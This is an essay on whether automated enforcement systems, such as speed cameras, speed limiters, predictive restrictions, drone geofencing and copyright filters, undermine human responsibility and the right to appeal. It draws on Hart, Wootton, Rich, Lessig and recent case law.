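# Whether automated systems that prevent error undermine human responsibility and the right to appeal

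## The question and the kinds of system involved

Governments increasingly use automated systems to enforce rules. Cameras record speeding cars and trigger fines, devices inside cars hold them to the speed limit, software flags people whom an authority expects to offend, and other software makes decisions about benefits that officers once made. These systems are meant to reduce mistakes by both the public and officials. Critics, many of them lawyers and philosophers, object that responsibility and appeal both depend on some room for error. People can be blamed for doing wrong or credited with doing right only if they are able to do wrong, and they can appeal against a decision only if it is open to argument. Defenders answer that the harm these systems prevent matters more, or that people remain responsible under them.

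The strength of the objection depends on the kind of system, and one example can illustrate most of the differences. A man is driving well over the speed limit on a clear road to get his wife, who is in labour, to hospital. The example adapts one that Custers (2023) mentions in passing in *The right to break the law*, where a camera fines a driver whose wife's waters have just broken and only a court can put the matter right.

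### One drive to the hospital

Suppose a police officer stops a man for speeding. Nothing prevented him from speeding, and he can explain himself on the spot to someone with the power to let him go. If the officer reports him anyway, he can explain again to a court, and then to a higher one. James Pipe, an English driver, had to go through every stage. In October 2010 an officer clocked him at 106 mph on the A12 in Essex. Pipe denied driving so fast, but said that in any case he was taking his girlfriend's nephew to hospital with a serious football injury. Magistrates convicted and fined him. *Phil Williams defends acquitted mercy dash motorist* (No5 Barristers' Chambers, 2012) recounts that the High Court overturned the verdict because the magistrates had misread the law on necessity, a defence for people who break a rule to avert a serious danger.

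If a camera replaces the officer, the man is as free to speed as before, since a camera doesn't slow his car, but he loses the conversation at the roadside. A notice arrives later, in many countries after a process with hardly any human involvement, and the first person he can reason with works in a ticket office or sits in court. That person may listen and still fine him. In New Zealand, a camera caught Duncan Stalker at 93 km/h, 43 over the limit. He told two justices of the peace that his wife had been having a baby in the car, and they fined him $250, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Speeding driver's wife was having baby*. LADbible's *Dad Prosecuted After Being Caught Speeding With His Wife In Labour* reported that an English driver caught by a camera at 101 mph received five penalty points and a £390 fine, when he had risked a fine of £2,500. His wife had told the local paper that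 they disputed only the size of the punishment, not the speeding, as reported in The Bromsgrove Standard's *Rubery couple slam 'extortionate' £2,500 speeding fine after labour hospital dash*. People also go to hearings to have someone weigh their circumstances, even when they expect to lose.

If the car will not exceed the speed limit, the man cannot choose to break it. He arrives late, or the baby is born in the car. He has committed no offence, so nobody sends him a notice and there is no case for a court to hear. Any complaint he has is against whoever required the limiter, and it would have been useful only before he got in. The limiter is an example of what Michael Rich, an American legal scholar, calls an impossibility structure, a mandated technical measure that makes a kind of offence effectively impossible instead of punishing it.

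Few real limiters are so absolute, because most have an override, a control that lets a person set aside what the system does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers of new cars be able to switch speed assistance off and to exceed the speed it prompts. American limiters for dangerous drivers are stricter. Judges in Virginia have been able to order them since July 2026, and Maryland's law took effect in October, according to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?* Washington State's programme, due to begin in 2029, allows three overrides in each calendar month under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025), so the man could get to hospital quickly there if he had not already used all three. New York's lawmakers were still arguing in May 2026 about how often a driver might override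 the device in an emergency, News 12 (2026) reported. The definition they enacted, in the New York State Senate's *Installation and operation of intelligent speed assistance devices* (2026), sets no number but allows an override "if necessary, based on traffic conditions", which does not obviously cover a wife in labour.

An authority could intervene even earlier, restricting the man's driving because a system forecasts that he will speed. It might order a limiter for his car alone. On the night of the birth, he would be unable to speed, like any driver with a limiter, while his neighbour still could. He could contest the order with the authority when it arrived, but he could not explain why he was speeding, because he would not yet have done it.

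New York's programme comes close to this arrangement. The city may order a limiter for an owner whose vehicle has received sixteen final findings of liability from school-zone speed cameras within twelve months. The order is formally a response to past conduct, but campaigners also treated the record as a predictor of future harm. Vehicles with sixteen or more violations are twice as likely to be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone, according to Families for Safe Streets' *New York Stop Super Speeders passed in final state budget*. The owner can contest the order before the device is installed, but cannot reopen the old tickets. Washington's law also lets a judge require a limiter as a condition of release before trial, when the defendant has not been convicted of the charge.

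Another kind of system acts on the official rather than the driver. Suppose the man's letter of explanation goes to an automated decision system, meaning software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. He was free to speed and to write the letter, but his reasons may make no difference to the decision. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of welfare offices, cites earlier research for the point that once a rule is encoded, officials can no longer use judgement in applying it to a particular case. Discretion passes from the front-line officer to the people who design the system. The man would then succeed only if a designer had anticipated a case like his.

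Authorities can also combine these systems. In New York, a camera penalises speeding, a running total of violations singles out the owner, and a limiter then prevents further speeding. If extended far enough, such combinations would approach perfect enforcement, which prevents or penalises every violation of a rule. Guenther's *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* examines the expectation that technology can control behaviour until no deviance is left.

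### Three kinds of error

"Preventing error" means something different in each of these arrangements. A conduct error is a wrong or a slip by the person subject to a rule, such as speeding. A judgement error is a mistake by the official who applies the rule. The magistrates in Pipe's case made one when they used the wrong test for necessity. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *James Pipe v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the High Court did not need to find that Pipe had been right to speed, only that the magistrates might have decided otherwise had they used the proper test. A machine error is a mistake by an automated system. In *Driver Wins Speed Camera Appeal*, Brady (2016) describes a van driver who said he had been doing 29 mph when a camera recorded him at 85. The authorities eventually accepted that the camera was wrong.

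A speed limiter prevents conduct errors, and software that takes over from an official is supposed to prevent judgement errors. Neither prevents machine errors, and either can add to them. For example, a limiter with an outdated map will slow a driver who is within the law. European legislators included an off switch partly because drivers may get false warnings in bad weather or where road markings conflict, according to the regulation's preamble, which the legal monitoring service Lexaris reproduces.

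The boundaries are not always sharp. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts how Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by automatically averaging their incomes, a method that a Royal Commission found unlawful. The scheme's designers intended the averaging. The people who chose that method made the mistake, and automation repeated it across recipients.

Another reason judgement errors are hard to remove cleanly is that taking away officials' latitude also prevents good decisions. In 2024 South Korea's professional baseball league handed the calling of balls and strikes from umpires to a machine. According to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine* (2026), this removed the part of the call that used to vary with context, such as the batter's reputation or the catcher's skill at receiving the pitch. Few people would defend favouring a star batter, but the officer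 who waves the man on to hospital is using the same latitude.

The hospital drive is also hard to describe in terms of prevention, because it may not be an error at all. If necessity justifies the speed, a limiter that holds the car back has prevented no wrong, and the limiter's intervention is the mistake. Courts have reached different conclusions in such cases. Decades ago a New Zealand magistrate dismissed a charge against a taxi driver carrying an urgent maternity patient, and decided that a taxi on that errand should be free to exceed the limit, according to *Speeding Charge Dismissed*, a report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. In 2021 a German appeal court in Düsseldorf accepted that an emergency can justify speeding if speeding is a suitable way to avert the danger. But it refused the defence to a doctor who drove his pregnant wife to hospital himself while her life was in danger,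 as IWW's *Rechtfertigung der Geschwindigkeitsüberschreitung durch Notstand* reports. The constable in Stalker's case objected that driving so fast might have caused further harm. People decide whether a particular drive was wrong by hearing the driver and weighing the risk, but a limiter without an override blocks all speeding without either step.

### Two claims, and three senses of "responsible"

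Critics often claim both that these systems remove the conditions of responsibility and that they remove appeal.

The word "responsible" has at least three senses here. The man is responsible for speeding in the sense that he did it knowingly and freely. Other people hold him responsible when they blame him, punish him or make him pay. A person takes responsibility by answering for a decision. For example, the officer who lets the man go would have to explain that decision if the man then hit someone.

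A person can be legally liable without being morally responsible, and the law often separates the two on purpose. *Law, Liberty and Technology* describes how courts and legislators came to hold sellers and employers to account for adulterated food or polluted water without proof of intent or negligence. New York's camera law similarly makes car owners liable for the fine, whoever was driving. In Washington, a driver with a speed limiter "remains exclusively responsible" for driving lawfully and cannot use the device as a defence. The legislature could decide whom the state will hold responsible, but not whether a driver whose car cannot speed deserves any credit for keeping to the limit.

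The claim about responsibility therefore takes a different form for each system. Critics of limiters say that a person who could not have done wrong has not really chosen to do right. H.L.A. Hart's picture of criminal law as a "choosing system", which gives people reasons to obey and leaves the choice to them, underlies much of this worry. Critics of prediction say that authorities burden people for things they have not done. Where software replaces an official, critics complain that nobody takes responsibility any more. Human Rights Watch's *Can Algorithms Save Us from Human Error* (2019) makes this complaint about sentencing, arguing that an algorithm may be more "rational" than a hungry or prejudiced judge, but that relieving the judge of responsibility for taking away someone's liberty offends human dignity.

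The claim about appeal concerns contestation, which means challenging a decision with reasons before someone who can change it. The man with the camera fine has a decision to challenge, while the man in the speed-limited car has only a device on the night. With technology of that sort, Custers writes, it may be unclear "on whose door to knock". Custers denies that citizens have any right to break the law, and is concerned instead with how legal rules change. *Inside Baseball* (2026), which examines a different automated strike zone, describes a further possibility, in which people stay involved and an appeal exists, but the algorithm has the final say.

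An automated system can undermine the right to appeal without undermining human responsibility, and vice versa. A Dutch court decided in 2024 that an authority had rightly imposed a €100 traffic penalty, so the driver's responsibility was not in doubt. The court still cut the penalty by a quarter because nobody had given her the chance to ask for a hearing at the earlier stage of her appeal (Rechtbank Noord-Nederland, *ECLI:NL:RBNNE:2024:5154*, 2024). An appeal can also be formally available but too expensive for most people. Richard Keedwell, a retired engineer, spent £30,000 disputing a £100 speeding fine on the ground that the camera was faulty or that another car had triggered it, and lost, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pensioner who fought fine is out £30,000 in legal costs* (2019). The camera had not limited his choice of speed. New York's limiter order does limit that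 choice, but the owner can formally contest it, under published criteria, before the device is installed. If the appeal works properly and the city upholds the order, the car still restricts for twelve months the choice that critics say responsibility requires.

Defenders can accept much of this and still think that critics should start with the victim instead of the offender. According to The Spokesman-Review's report on Washington State's limiter law, a driver there ran a red light at 112 mph in March 2024, after three speed-related crashes in eleven months. Four people died, and the driver went to prison for more than seventeen years. A working limiter might have saved those four lives and kept the driver out of prison. Fewer offences also mean fewer people who need to appeal. A police officer on Staten Island collected 547 speed-camera and red-light violations after 2022. Streetsblog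 NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's 'Stop Super Speeders' Proposal* (2026) notes that if New York's law had been in force, his truck could not have exceeded the limit in school zones from about a month after he bought it, and he would have kept driving and saved tens of thousands of dollars.

That is a strong argument about drivers like him, whose speeding no court would excuse. It is weaker for the man with his wife beside him, who may be one of the few people the system stops from doing something a court would have allowed. The number of appeals can also fall because fewer people have grounds for one, or because fewer can get a hearing. According to the welfare study, an effective appeal procedure forces a system to bear part of the burden of its own errors, so if appeals become rare because people can't get a hearing, the authority has one less reason to correct the system.

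## Why criminal law ties responsibility to choice

A court that excuses the man who sped to the hospital accepts that he was speeding, but recognizes that the danger to his wife left him little choice. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why courts should make such allowances. He called the facts that justify them excusing conditions. People are not liable to punishment, at least for serious crimes, if they were unconscious during the forbidden act, or mistaken about what their movements would do or whom they would affect. Threats or other gross coercion can also excuse them, as can certain kinds of mental disease.

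Hart did not mean the list to be complete. It omits necessity, the defence James Pipe raised over his drive down the A12. Mousourakis (1998), in *Character, Choice and Criminal Responsibility*, reports that Canada's Supreme Court treats necessity as an excuse too. On that view, a court can acquit the driver without approving of what he did.

Hart was writing for a volume on determinism, the thesis that scientific laws govern everything people do. Some determinists concluded that the difference between excused and unexcused acts could not matter. Hart wanted a reason for excuses that would hold even if determinism were true, so his argument does not depend on any special freedom of the will.

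### Two explanations that Hart rejected

One familiar explanation is that punishment requires moral guilt, which a person with an excuse lacks. Jerome Hall, an American writer on criminal law, held that people could be liable only for voluntarily doing a moral wrong. The English judge Lord Denning wrote that a punishable act "must be morally blameworthy, it must be a sin".

Hart replied that no actual legal system works like this. Legislatures create many offences to make an economic scheme work, such as a state monopoly of road or rail transport, and people may see nothing immoral in the act itself. If the laws as a whole do more good than harm, the state can still fairly punish someone who breaks one of these rules deliberately. It would be unfair to punish someone who broke it by accident. Speed limits fit this account well, since nobody thinks that driving at 31 mph is immoral if driving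 at 30 mph is not. Hart therefore accepted the principle that the state may punish only people who voluntarily broke the law, but rejected the principle that it may punish only people who voluntarily did a moral wrong. He thought that Hall had confused the two by assuming that the only alternative to moral guilt was strict liability, meaning liability whatever the person knew or intended.

The other explanation came from Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, and Hart named it the economy of threats. The state threatens punishment to prevent crime, but punishment causes suffering, so the state should not inflict it where it prevents nothing. A small child or an insane person cannot respond to the threat. Someone who acts by mistake can respond to threats in general, but the threat could not have prevented that particular act. Bentham therefore opposed punishing any of them.

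Hart found a gap in Bentham's reasoning. The threat of punishment may have been useless against the person who blacked out at the wheel, but punishing him might still deter others. Some people commit crimes hoping to pass them off as accidents or blackouts, and they might not do so if courts accepted no excuses. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, regards this objection as decisive against Bentham. Gardner is less satisfied with Hart's response to John Rawls, who suggested that the good done by the whole practice of punishment might justify a rule against punishing the innocent.

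Hart also thought that Bentham had misunderstood whom excuses are for. Bentham held that a court excuses the man who blacked out because excusing him does no harm to everyone else, whereas Hart thought the excuse protects the man against everyone else. He believed that even if excuses made the criminal law less effective, people would not consider that reason enough to abolish them, or would at least know that they had given up one principle for another.

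### What a choosing system secures

Hart's own explanation starts with wills, contracts, gifts and marriages. Courts can set these aside for mistake, coercion or insanity, much the same conditions that excuse a crime, for reasons unrelated to wickedness or deterrence. People make wills and contracts so that their own choices determine what happens later and they can plan around the result. Someone who signs under threat carries out another person's choice, and someone who signs by mistake may bring about something they did not choose.

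Criminal law can serve people in a similar way if it works as a choosing system, in which people can find out, at least in general terms, what penalties they face for acting in certain ways, and remain free to act. Matravers and Cocoru, in *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility*, set out the three advantages Hart claimed for such a system.

1. People can predict when sanctions will fall on them. Most people can be confident that they will not set out to hit anyone this year, but they cannot be confident that they will never bump into anyone. Without excuses, Hart wrote, a collision alone could land a person in jail.
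2. People's choices help to determine whether sanctions fall on them. They can weigh what they would give up by obeying against the penalty for disobeying.
3. Anyone whom the state punishes has at least had the satisfaction of the act, so the punishment is the price of something he chose to have.

The third advantage is the least convincing. Matravers and Cocoru are surprised that Hart writes about prices, since he also insisted that punishment is different from a tax on conduct. Hart defended it by arguing that some laws are evil, and that in Nazi Germany, for example, we might be thankful if such laws punished only people who had knowingly broken them. Matravers and Cocoru doubt that anyone could be thankful that Nazi penalties fell on Jews who knowingly refused to register but spared those who had merely neglected to. Hart admitted that a deliberate criminal would take little comfort from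 the thought that he had enjoyed his crime, and that the choice is worth little to someone driven to steal by hunger. He allowed that gross economic need might have to become an excuse.

The first two advantages are stronger, and Hart was willing to accept more crime to keep them. He conceded that excuses probably make threats less effective, because criminals can fake them and juries can make mistakes. People who want the greatest possible protection from crime have a claim, but an individual also has a claim to be treated as "a choosing being". Hart therefore preferred a system with excuses to total strict liability, hypnosis, propaganda or conditioning, even though any of these might produce more obedience than the criminal law does. Conditioning, for example, does not give people a reason to obey and let them decide whether to act on it.

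Hart objected on similar grounds to the regime in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, where officials send people with criminal tendencies away for indefinite treatment. Even if compulsory treatment cut crime, people would lose the ability to foresee official interference in their lives and avoid it by their own choices.

Hart accepted that most people obey the law without thinking about the penalty. But he thought it important that anyone could at any time ask "Shall I obey or pay?", because that possibility secures the advantages of tying responsibility to choice.

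### Wootton's case for asking afterwards

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist who had sat for many years as a magistrate, thought the law considered state of mind in the wrong place. The definitions of most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. In *The Function of the Courts*, Wootton (1963) argued that this requirement makes sense only if courts exist to punish wickedness. If they exist to prevent harm, she argued, it is absurd for them to ignore harm that people do carelessly or by accident, since a man run over by an incompetent motorist is just as dead as one who was stabbed.

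Wootton's best example was driving. In 1961 the courts convicted 299 people of causing death by dangerous driving, more than five times as many as they convicted of murder. Few of those drivers would have meant to hurt anyone, and it is very hard to say where a piece of bad driving falls between accident and gross fault. Wootton wanted courts to establish first whether the person had done the forbidden act. They would consider state of mind only after conviction, when deciding how to stop it happening again, because a careless driver and a murderer need different treatment.

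She did not propose to treat people who had done nothing. But Matravers and Cocoru point out that her later reasons for waiting until someone had committed an offence were mainly practical, such as that acting earlier would create too much work. Her theory contains no principle against acting earlier.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought her conclusion plainly did not follow. In *On Guilt, Responsibility and Punishment* (1975), he agreed that the criminal law aims to prevent crime. But having an aim does not commit anyone to every means of achieving it. A fire service exists to prevent fires, and fires would spread less if houses stood at least a hundred yards apart, yet nobody thinks the service should enforce such a rule. Other interests count, and so do moral limits on what the state may do to people.

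Ross also described life without the requirement of fault. Any accidental jostle would become a matter for the police, and anyone who had innocently bought stolen goods could face a charge of receiving them. People could no longer avoid criminal liability by trying to. He granted that strict liability would make people more careful at first, and that some might take the train instead of driving. In the long run, though, he expected the law to prevent less crime, because public disapproval helps prevent crime and the law's influence depends on people accepting its punishments as just.

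Hart's replies overlapped with these. He argued that a society can try to reduce crime while refusing to punish people who had no fair chance to obey, just as it can pursue other goals within limits. Some crimes also cannot be defined without reference to a state of mind. A failed attempt at murder may look innocent until someone shows what the person intended. Hart also argued that the law would deter less if conviction no longer carried any stigma, but Wootton's position was stronger here. Hart cited no evidence, and when Ross made the same point, she called it extremely naïve and referred him to a chapter of research findings.

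Wootton's other main argument was that courts cannot reliably tell someone who did not resist an impulse from someone who could not. Hart partly conceded this and was prepared to consider offenders' mental abnormality only after conviction, which is close to what Wootton wanted for everyone. He would not do the same for mistake and accident, which are easier to prove.

### Strict liability and speeding

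Most scholars think Hart won the argument, according to Matravers and Cocoru, but legislatures have often done what Wootton recommended. She believed that strict liability already covered most criminal cases in 1963, and it has spread since. English judges have excused this by saying that such offences are not "truly criminal" and bring no real disgrace. Mousourakis gives illegal parking and cycling without lights as examples of offences that require little or no fault. Speeding is usually another, so a driver who honestly misread the speedometer is still guilty, though the mistake may reduce the penalty.

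Hart called strict liability "odious" and accepted it only reluctantly. But strict liability for speeding departs from his principle less than it may seem to, because he did not object to punishing carelessness. Stewart (1999), in *Legality and Morality in H.L.A. Hart's Theory of Criminal Law*, compares two drivers who each hit a car pulling out in front of them. One was driving at the speed limit and the other was twenty miles an hour over it. Neither was thinking about the danger, yet only the second is likely to be at fault. On Hart's account, the state may punish a careless person who was able to take care, which includes most drivers who drift over the limit without noticing. By his standard, strict liability is unfair to a smaller group, such as drivers whose speedometers were faulty or who could not have seen the sign.

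So a critic who complains that a speed camera takes no account of what the driver knew is objecting to the offence rather than the camera. A police officer who caught the same driver could also report him without proving that he knew his speed. The officer could choose not to report him, but that is a matter of discretion and has little to do with Hart's argument.

### From punishing to preventing

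Hart's argument is about whom the state may punish, and a speed limiter punishes nobody. Gardner notes that Hart's rule only removes an objection to punishing the guilty and gives no positive reason to punish them. Hart thought that the purpose of punishment was to reduce offences, and that the suffering it causes always counts against it. A device that stops offences seems to achieve that purpose without the suffering, and nothing in his argument requires that people commit offences.

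A reliable limiter even provides the first of Hart's advantages. Under strict liability, a driver with a faulty speedometer can get a fine he could not have foreseen. If the car will not exceed the limit, he cannot get that fine. The advantage disappears if the limiter fails. In Washington State, where the device is no defence, a court could convict a driver who trusted a faulty limiter of the offence it was supposed to prevent. That would be unfair in the way Hart described, but the unfairness would come from convicting the driver, not from limiting the car.

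An objector therefore cannot use Hart to show that limiters are a kind of unfair punishment, but can still point to his reason for caring about fair punishment, which was largely freedom. Hart wrote that punishment limited by excuses "maximizes individual freedom within the coercive framework of law", and the second advantage he saw in a choosing system was that people could weigh obedience against the penalty. The hospital driver who meets a speed camera can decide that reaching the maternity ward is worth a fine. If his car has a limiter and no override, he can no longer choose to speed and pay the fine.

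In a passage Stewart quotes, Hart wrote that people see each other's movements as expressions of intentions and choices, and that the law would fail to reflect this if it treated people "merely as alterable, predictable, curable or manipulable things". He added that making punishment depend on responsibility encourages self-restraint. A driver whose car cannot exceed the limit does not need to restrain himself from speeding. The German legal theorist Klaus Günther has developed a related worry about what people stop learning when they cannot break rules.

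This is a real objection, but a weaker one than unfair punishment. Hart was discussing how the law should judge what people have done, and limiting a car's speed doesn't involve judging anyone. A limiter also differs from hypnosis because it acts on the car, not on the driver's mind. The driver can still want to speed, think the limit foolish and campaign to change it, but he can't act on his opinion by driving faster. That loss matters more when he is trying to reach a hospital than when he is racing through a red light.

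The objection is also stronger if a state could extend limiters to any rule it liked. When a law is unjust, a system that leaves people a choice at least lets them refuse to obey and face the consequences. Michael Rich raises this kind of concern about "impossibility structures", which make it impossible to break a law. The objection is weaker against a limiter that enforces a published speed limit in a country where drivers can vote for the people who set it.

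Hart's argument leaves open whether a driver who cannot speed deserves credit for keeping to the limit. He said he was explaining only legal responsibility, and he doubted that the same reasoning could defend moral responsibility. Mousourakis prefers a rival theory of criminal responsibility, on which an offence matters because of what it reveals about the offender's character, and an excuse works by blocking that inference. This theory suggests a different objection to speed limiters, that they make careful and reckless drivers look the same to an observer. That would make it harder to know whom to praise or blame, but it would not show that neither driver is responsible for how he drives. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tested whether people can be responsible when they have no alternative, using cases in which a person could not have done otherwise but never tried to.

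## Systems that make breaking a rule impossible

Unlike the devices in Frankfurt's cases, real ones rarely leave a person with no alternative, because they fail and people find ways around them. How much choice a device leaves, and how often it stops someone who was doing nothing wrong, depends on how engineers build it and on what the law requires of them.

### Sensor, program, block

Such a system has a sensor that measures something, a program that compares the measurement with a rule, and a device that blocks the act if the two conflict. One example is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which American regulators and carmakers have been developing since 2008. An infrared sensor estimates the alcohol in the driver's breath, or in the tissue under the skin of a finger. A program compares the estimate with the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood in nearly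 every US state, and the car will not move if the estimate is too high.

The sensor can give a wrong reading, the program can apply a test that differs from the law, and the block can be dangerous if it comes too late. A car that stops in a traffic lane, for example, may cause the crash the block was meant to prevent.

Drunk driving is unusually easy to prevent automatically because legislatures have defined it by a blood alcohol limit. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) explains that most crimes are harder to prevent this way because they depend on intent or on circumstances that no instrument can measure. Engineers then have to choose something measurable as a substitute, which will catch lawful conduct, miss unlawful conduct, or both. A copyright filter can detect that a video contains a particular song, but it cannot reliably tell whether the video is a parody, which may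 make the use lawful.

Legislators could close the gap by making it a crime to evade the device. Car theft would then mean taking a car by evading its anti-theft lock. The device could no longer misclassify anyone, but Rich objects that the offence would no longer be connected to the wrong that justified it.

### From architecture to impossibility

The best-known account of this kind of control is *The Law of the Horse*, by the American law professor Lawrence Lessig (1999). Lessig was replying to the belief, common in the 1990s, that governments could not regulate behaviour on the internet. He argued that law is only one of four things that constrain people, along with social norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the physical world and, online, the software and hardware. Law and norms threaten a penalty afterwards, whereas architecture works at once, as when a wall stops a burglar whether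 or not he fears prison.

Governments can use law to change the other three. To reduce smoking, a government could ban cigarettes, tax them, pay for advertisements against them or order manufacturers to remove the nicotine. Lessig thought Congress could keep children away from online pornography without threatening them with punishment. It would require browser makers to add a setting that identifies the user as a child, and require websites to refuse visitors who had it switched on.

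Lessig later worried about who would answer for this control. In *Code version 2.0* (2006), he observed that private companies write most of the software that governs life online, while the US Constitution mainly restrains the government, so much of what amounts to law was developing outside constitutional review. The American legal scholar Ryan Calo adds in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement* that control by design can upset the separation of powers, because no case reaches prosecutors or judges. He also asks critics whether, if a government could make murder impossible, anyone would really want it to refuse.

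Rich's term "impossibility structure" covers only some of what Lessig called architecture, and a measure must meet three conditions to qualify. A government must be behind it, even if only indirectly, for instance by withholding money from carmakers that don't cooperate. The measure must make the offence practically impossible, so a device that braked every car at a red light would qualify but a red-light camera does not. It must also apply to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is likely to offend.

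On this definition, the speed limiters that American courts and cities order for dangerous drivers are ordinary crime control, because a finding about the driver justifies the restriction. A mandatory limiter with no override in every new car would be an impossibility structure. The government would need some other justification for it, since most of the drivers it restrained would have done nothing to deserve the restriction.

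### When a government may require one

Rich weighs the advantages and disadvantages of prevention case by case. The main benefit is preventing harm, but prevention also avoids the expense of punishment and the harm it does to offenders and their families. Prison cost nearly $24,000 a year per inmate when he wrote. A device that prevents drunk driving also treats drivers alike, whereas police officers choose whom to stop and may choose unfairly. At American sobriety checkpoints, officers typically arrest about one in every hundred drivers they stop and delay the rest needlessly.

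Nobody has a legal right to commit crimes, and Rich thinks a court would almost certainly reject a claim from someone whose only complaint was that a device had prevented one. He sees stronger objections where the offence is too minor to deserve criminal punishment, where the law protects people only from themselves, or where the device also interferes with something the constitution protects, such as speech. These objections mostly don't apply to devices that prevent drunk driving, because drunk driving kills other people and there is no constitutional right to drive. The case for these devices is weakest for drivers just over the limit. Juries often sympathise with such drivers, and of the nearly 10,000 deaths in 2010 that involved a driver over the limit, more than 6,000 involved one at almost twice the limit or more.

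Speeding is a less clear case. People may accept a low speed limit partly because they know the police will not enforce it every time. Any limit also only roughly matches safe driving. Some people could safely go faster on some roads at some hours, and a device that holds everyone to the limit restrains them more often for no benefit.

Breaking the law can sometimes do good. A ship's captain may enter a closed port to escape a storm, and prosecutors or courts will usually excuse him. Other people break a law in order to challenge it. Richard and Mildred Loving appealed against their convictions under Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and in 1967 the US Supreme Court struck the ban down. Rich fears that if a state can make an offence impossible, opponents of the law will have no conviction to appeal. Calo makes the same point about Rosa Parks, whose protest on the bus would have been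 impossible under such a system.

The objection is serious, but people can sometimes challenge a rule in court even when they cannot break it. Same-sex couples in much of the United States could not marry because officials would not give them a licence. They sued, and in 2015 they won. They knew what the state was stopping them from doing, which official had refused them, and that a court would hear the case. Someone blocked by a device needs to know the same three things to challenge it.

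Rich worries that public debate may not happen when a device prevents people from breaking a law. A trial is public, and people who hear about it may decide that the law is unjust. When a device removes an option, the person affected may not notice, or may not know that the government removed it. This is plausible for a filter deep in an internet provider's network but much less plausible for a car. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required new cars to have a lock that prevented them from starting unless the occupants had fastened their seat belts. Drivers noticed immediately, complained of "Big Brother", and got Congress to forbid the requirement.

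Rich also considers what hearing the state owes a driver whom the device has wrongly blocked. A hearing before the block would defeat the purpose, since the device must stop a drunk driver immediately. He concludes that a hearing afterwards would probably satisfy the US Constitution, and that the device should keep a record for the driver to use as evidence. A later hearing cannot undo a missed hospital appointment, but it could lead to compensation and reveal recurring faults. However, the same record could show an insurer how often the driver drives after a glass of wine.

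### Rules computed for the moment

One answer to the complaint that rules are too crude is to make them more specific. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Rules tell people exactly what to do but fit some situations badly, while standards fit more situations but may leave people unsure what was required until a court decides. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predicted that technology would make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would use predictions to translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called microdirectives. People would receive the one command that applied to them at the moment of choice.

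For the man driving his wife to hospital, the goal might be to minimise road deaths while allowing for the value of getting somewhere quickly. His dashboard might show a limit of 110 km/h on an empty dry road and 30 km/h outside a school. If the system also had information that his wife was in labour, it might show a higher limit, and he could legally drive at that speed. Much of Rich's complaint about overbroad rules would no longer apply, because the rule would already include the exception.

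This depends on the system having the relevant facts and a way to check them. Someone would also have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one additional death, which legislators now decide only vaguely when they set a speed limit. The driver also loses part of the first advantage Hart saw in a choosing system. He knows exactly what the law requires of him now, but he could not have looked it up the night before, and a rule that applied to one car for one minute is hard to show to a lawyer or a member of parliament.

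A microdirective is only an instruction, but a car could also enforce it. The driver would have to argue afterwards that the prediction was wrong, perhaps without access to the data it was based on.

### What people can override

The systems now in use differ most in what people can do when a system wrongly blocks them. Every new car registered in the EU since July 2024 must have speed assistance, but a warning sound can be enough to satisfy the rules. The driver can switch the system off, though it turns back on each time the car starts. It is a persistent reminder and would not meet Rich's definition.

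Geofencing can keep a drone out of restricted airspace, such as the area around an airport, by comparing the drone's satellite position with a map. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, used to program its aircraft not to take off in some restricted zones. Pilots could unlock certain zones themselves through a verified account, but for others they had to send the company proof of official permission. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. The company said that unlocking had delayed customers, including public safety agencies, and that operators are responsible for flying legally. Critics objected to the timing, because a drone had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles days earlier. DJI had adopted the blocks voluntarily, so it could remove them without a legislature's approval.

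Copyright filters leave users with less control. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a large platform such as YouTube is liable for infringing uploads unless it makes best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. A platform that receives millions of uploads has no practical way to comply without filters, although the directive does not mention them. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the provision, arguing that it threatened freedom of expression.

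In April 2022, in case C-401/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld Article 17 of the EU's Copyright Directive but limited what it could require. The court accepted that platforms would have to check uploads automatically before publication, and that this restricts freedom of expression. It held that a filter would be incompatible with that freedom if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, and could therefore block lawful ones. Platforms also don't have to block material if they could establish the infringement only by making their own independent assessment, as they might with a disputed parody.

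The directive also gives users a complaints procedure, with human review and access to a court. In Poland's case, the court treated this procedure as an additional safeguard for lawful uploads that a platform blocks despite the earlier protections, and did not consider it enough on its own. Although a complaint can get a wrongly blocked video restored, a parody of this morning's speech may be worthless by the time somebody reviews it, and many users will not bother to complain.

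The court did not explain how to build a filter that meets its test. Germany's 2021 law offers one approach. Platforms must generally leave an upload online if it uses less than half of a work, combines it with other material, and either takes only a very short extract, such as up to fifteen seconds of video, or is marked by the user as legally permitted. The rightholder can then complain, but the video stays available during the dispute, so the user can in effect override the filter.

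American drivers may be unable to override technology that stops them from driving while impaired. In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and can "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The detection must be passive, so the driver does not have to blow into anything. The statute's definition neither requires nor forbids an override, so NHTSA would decide whether to allow one. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years.

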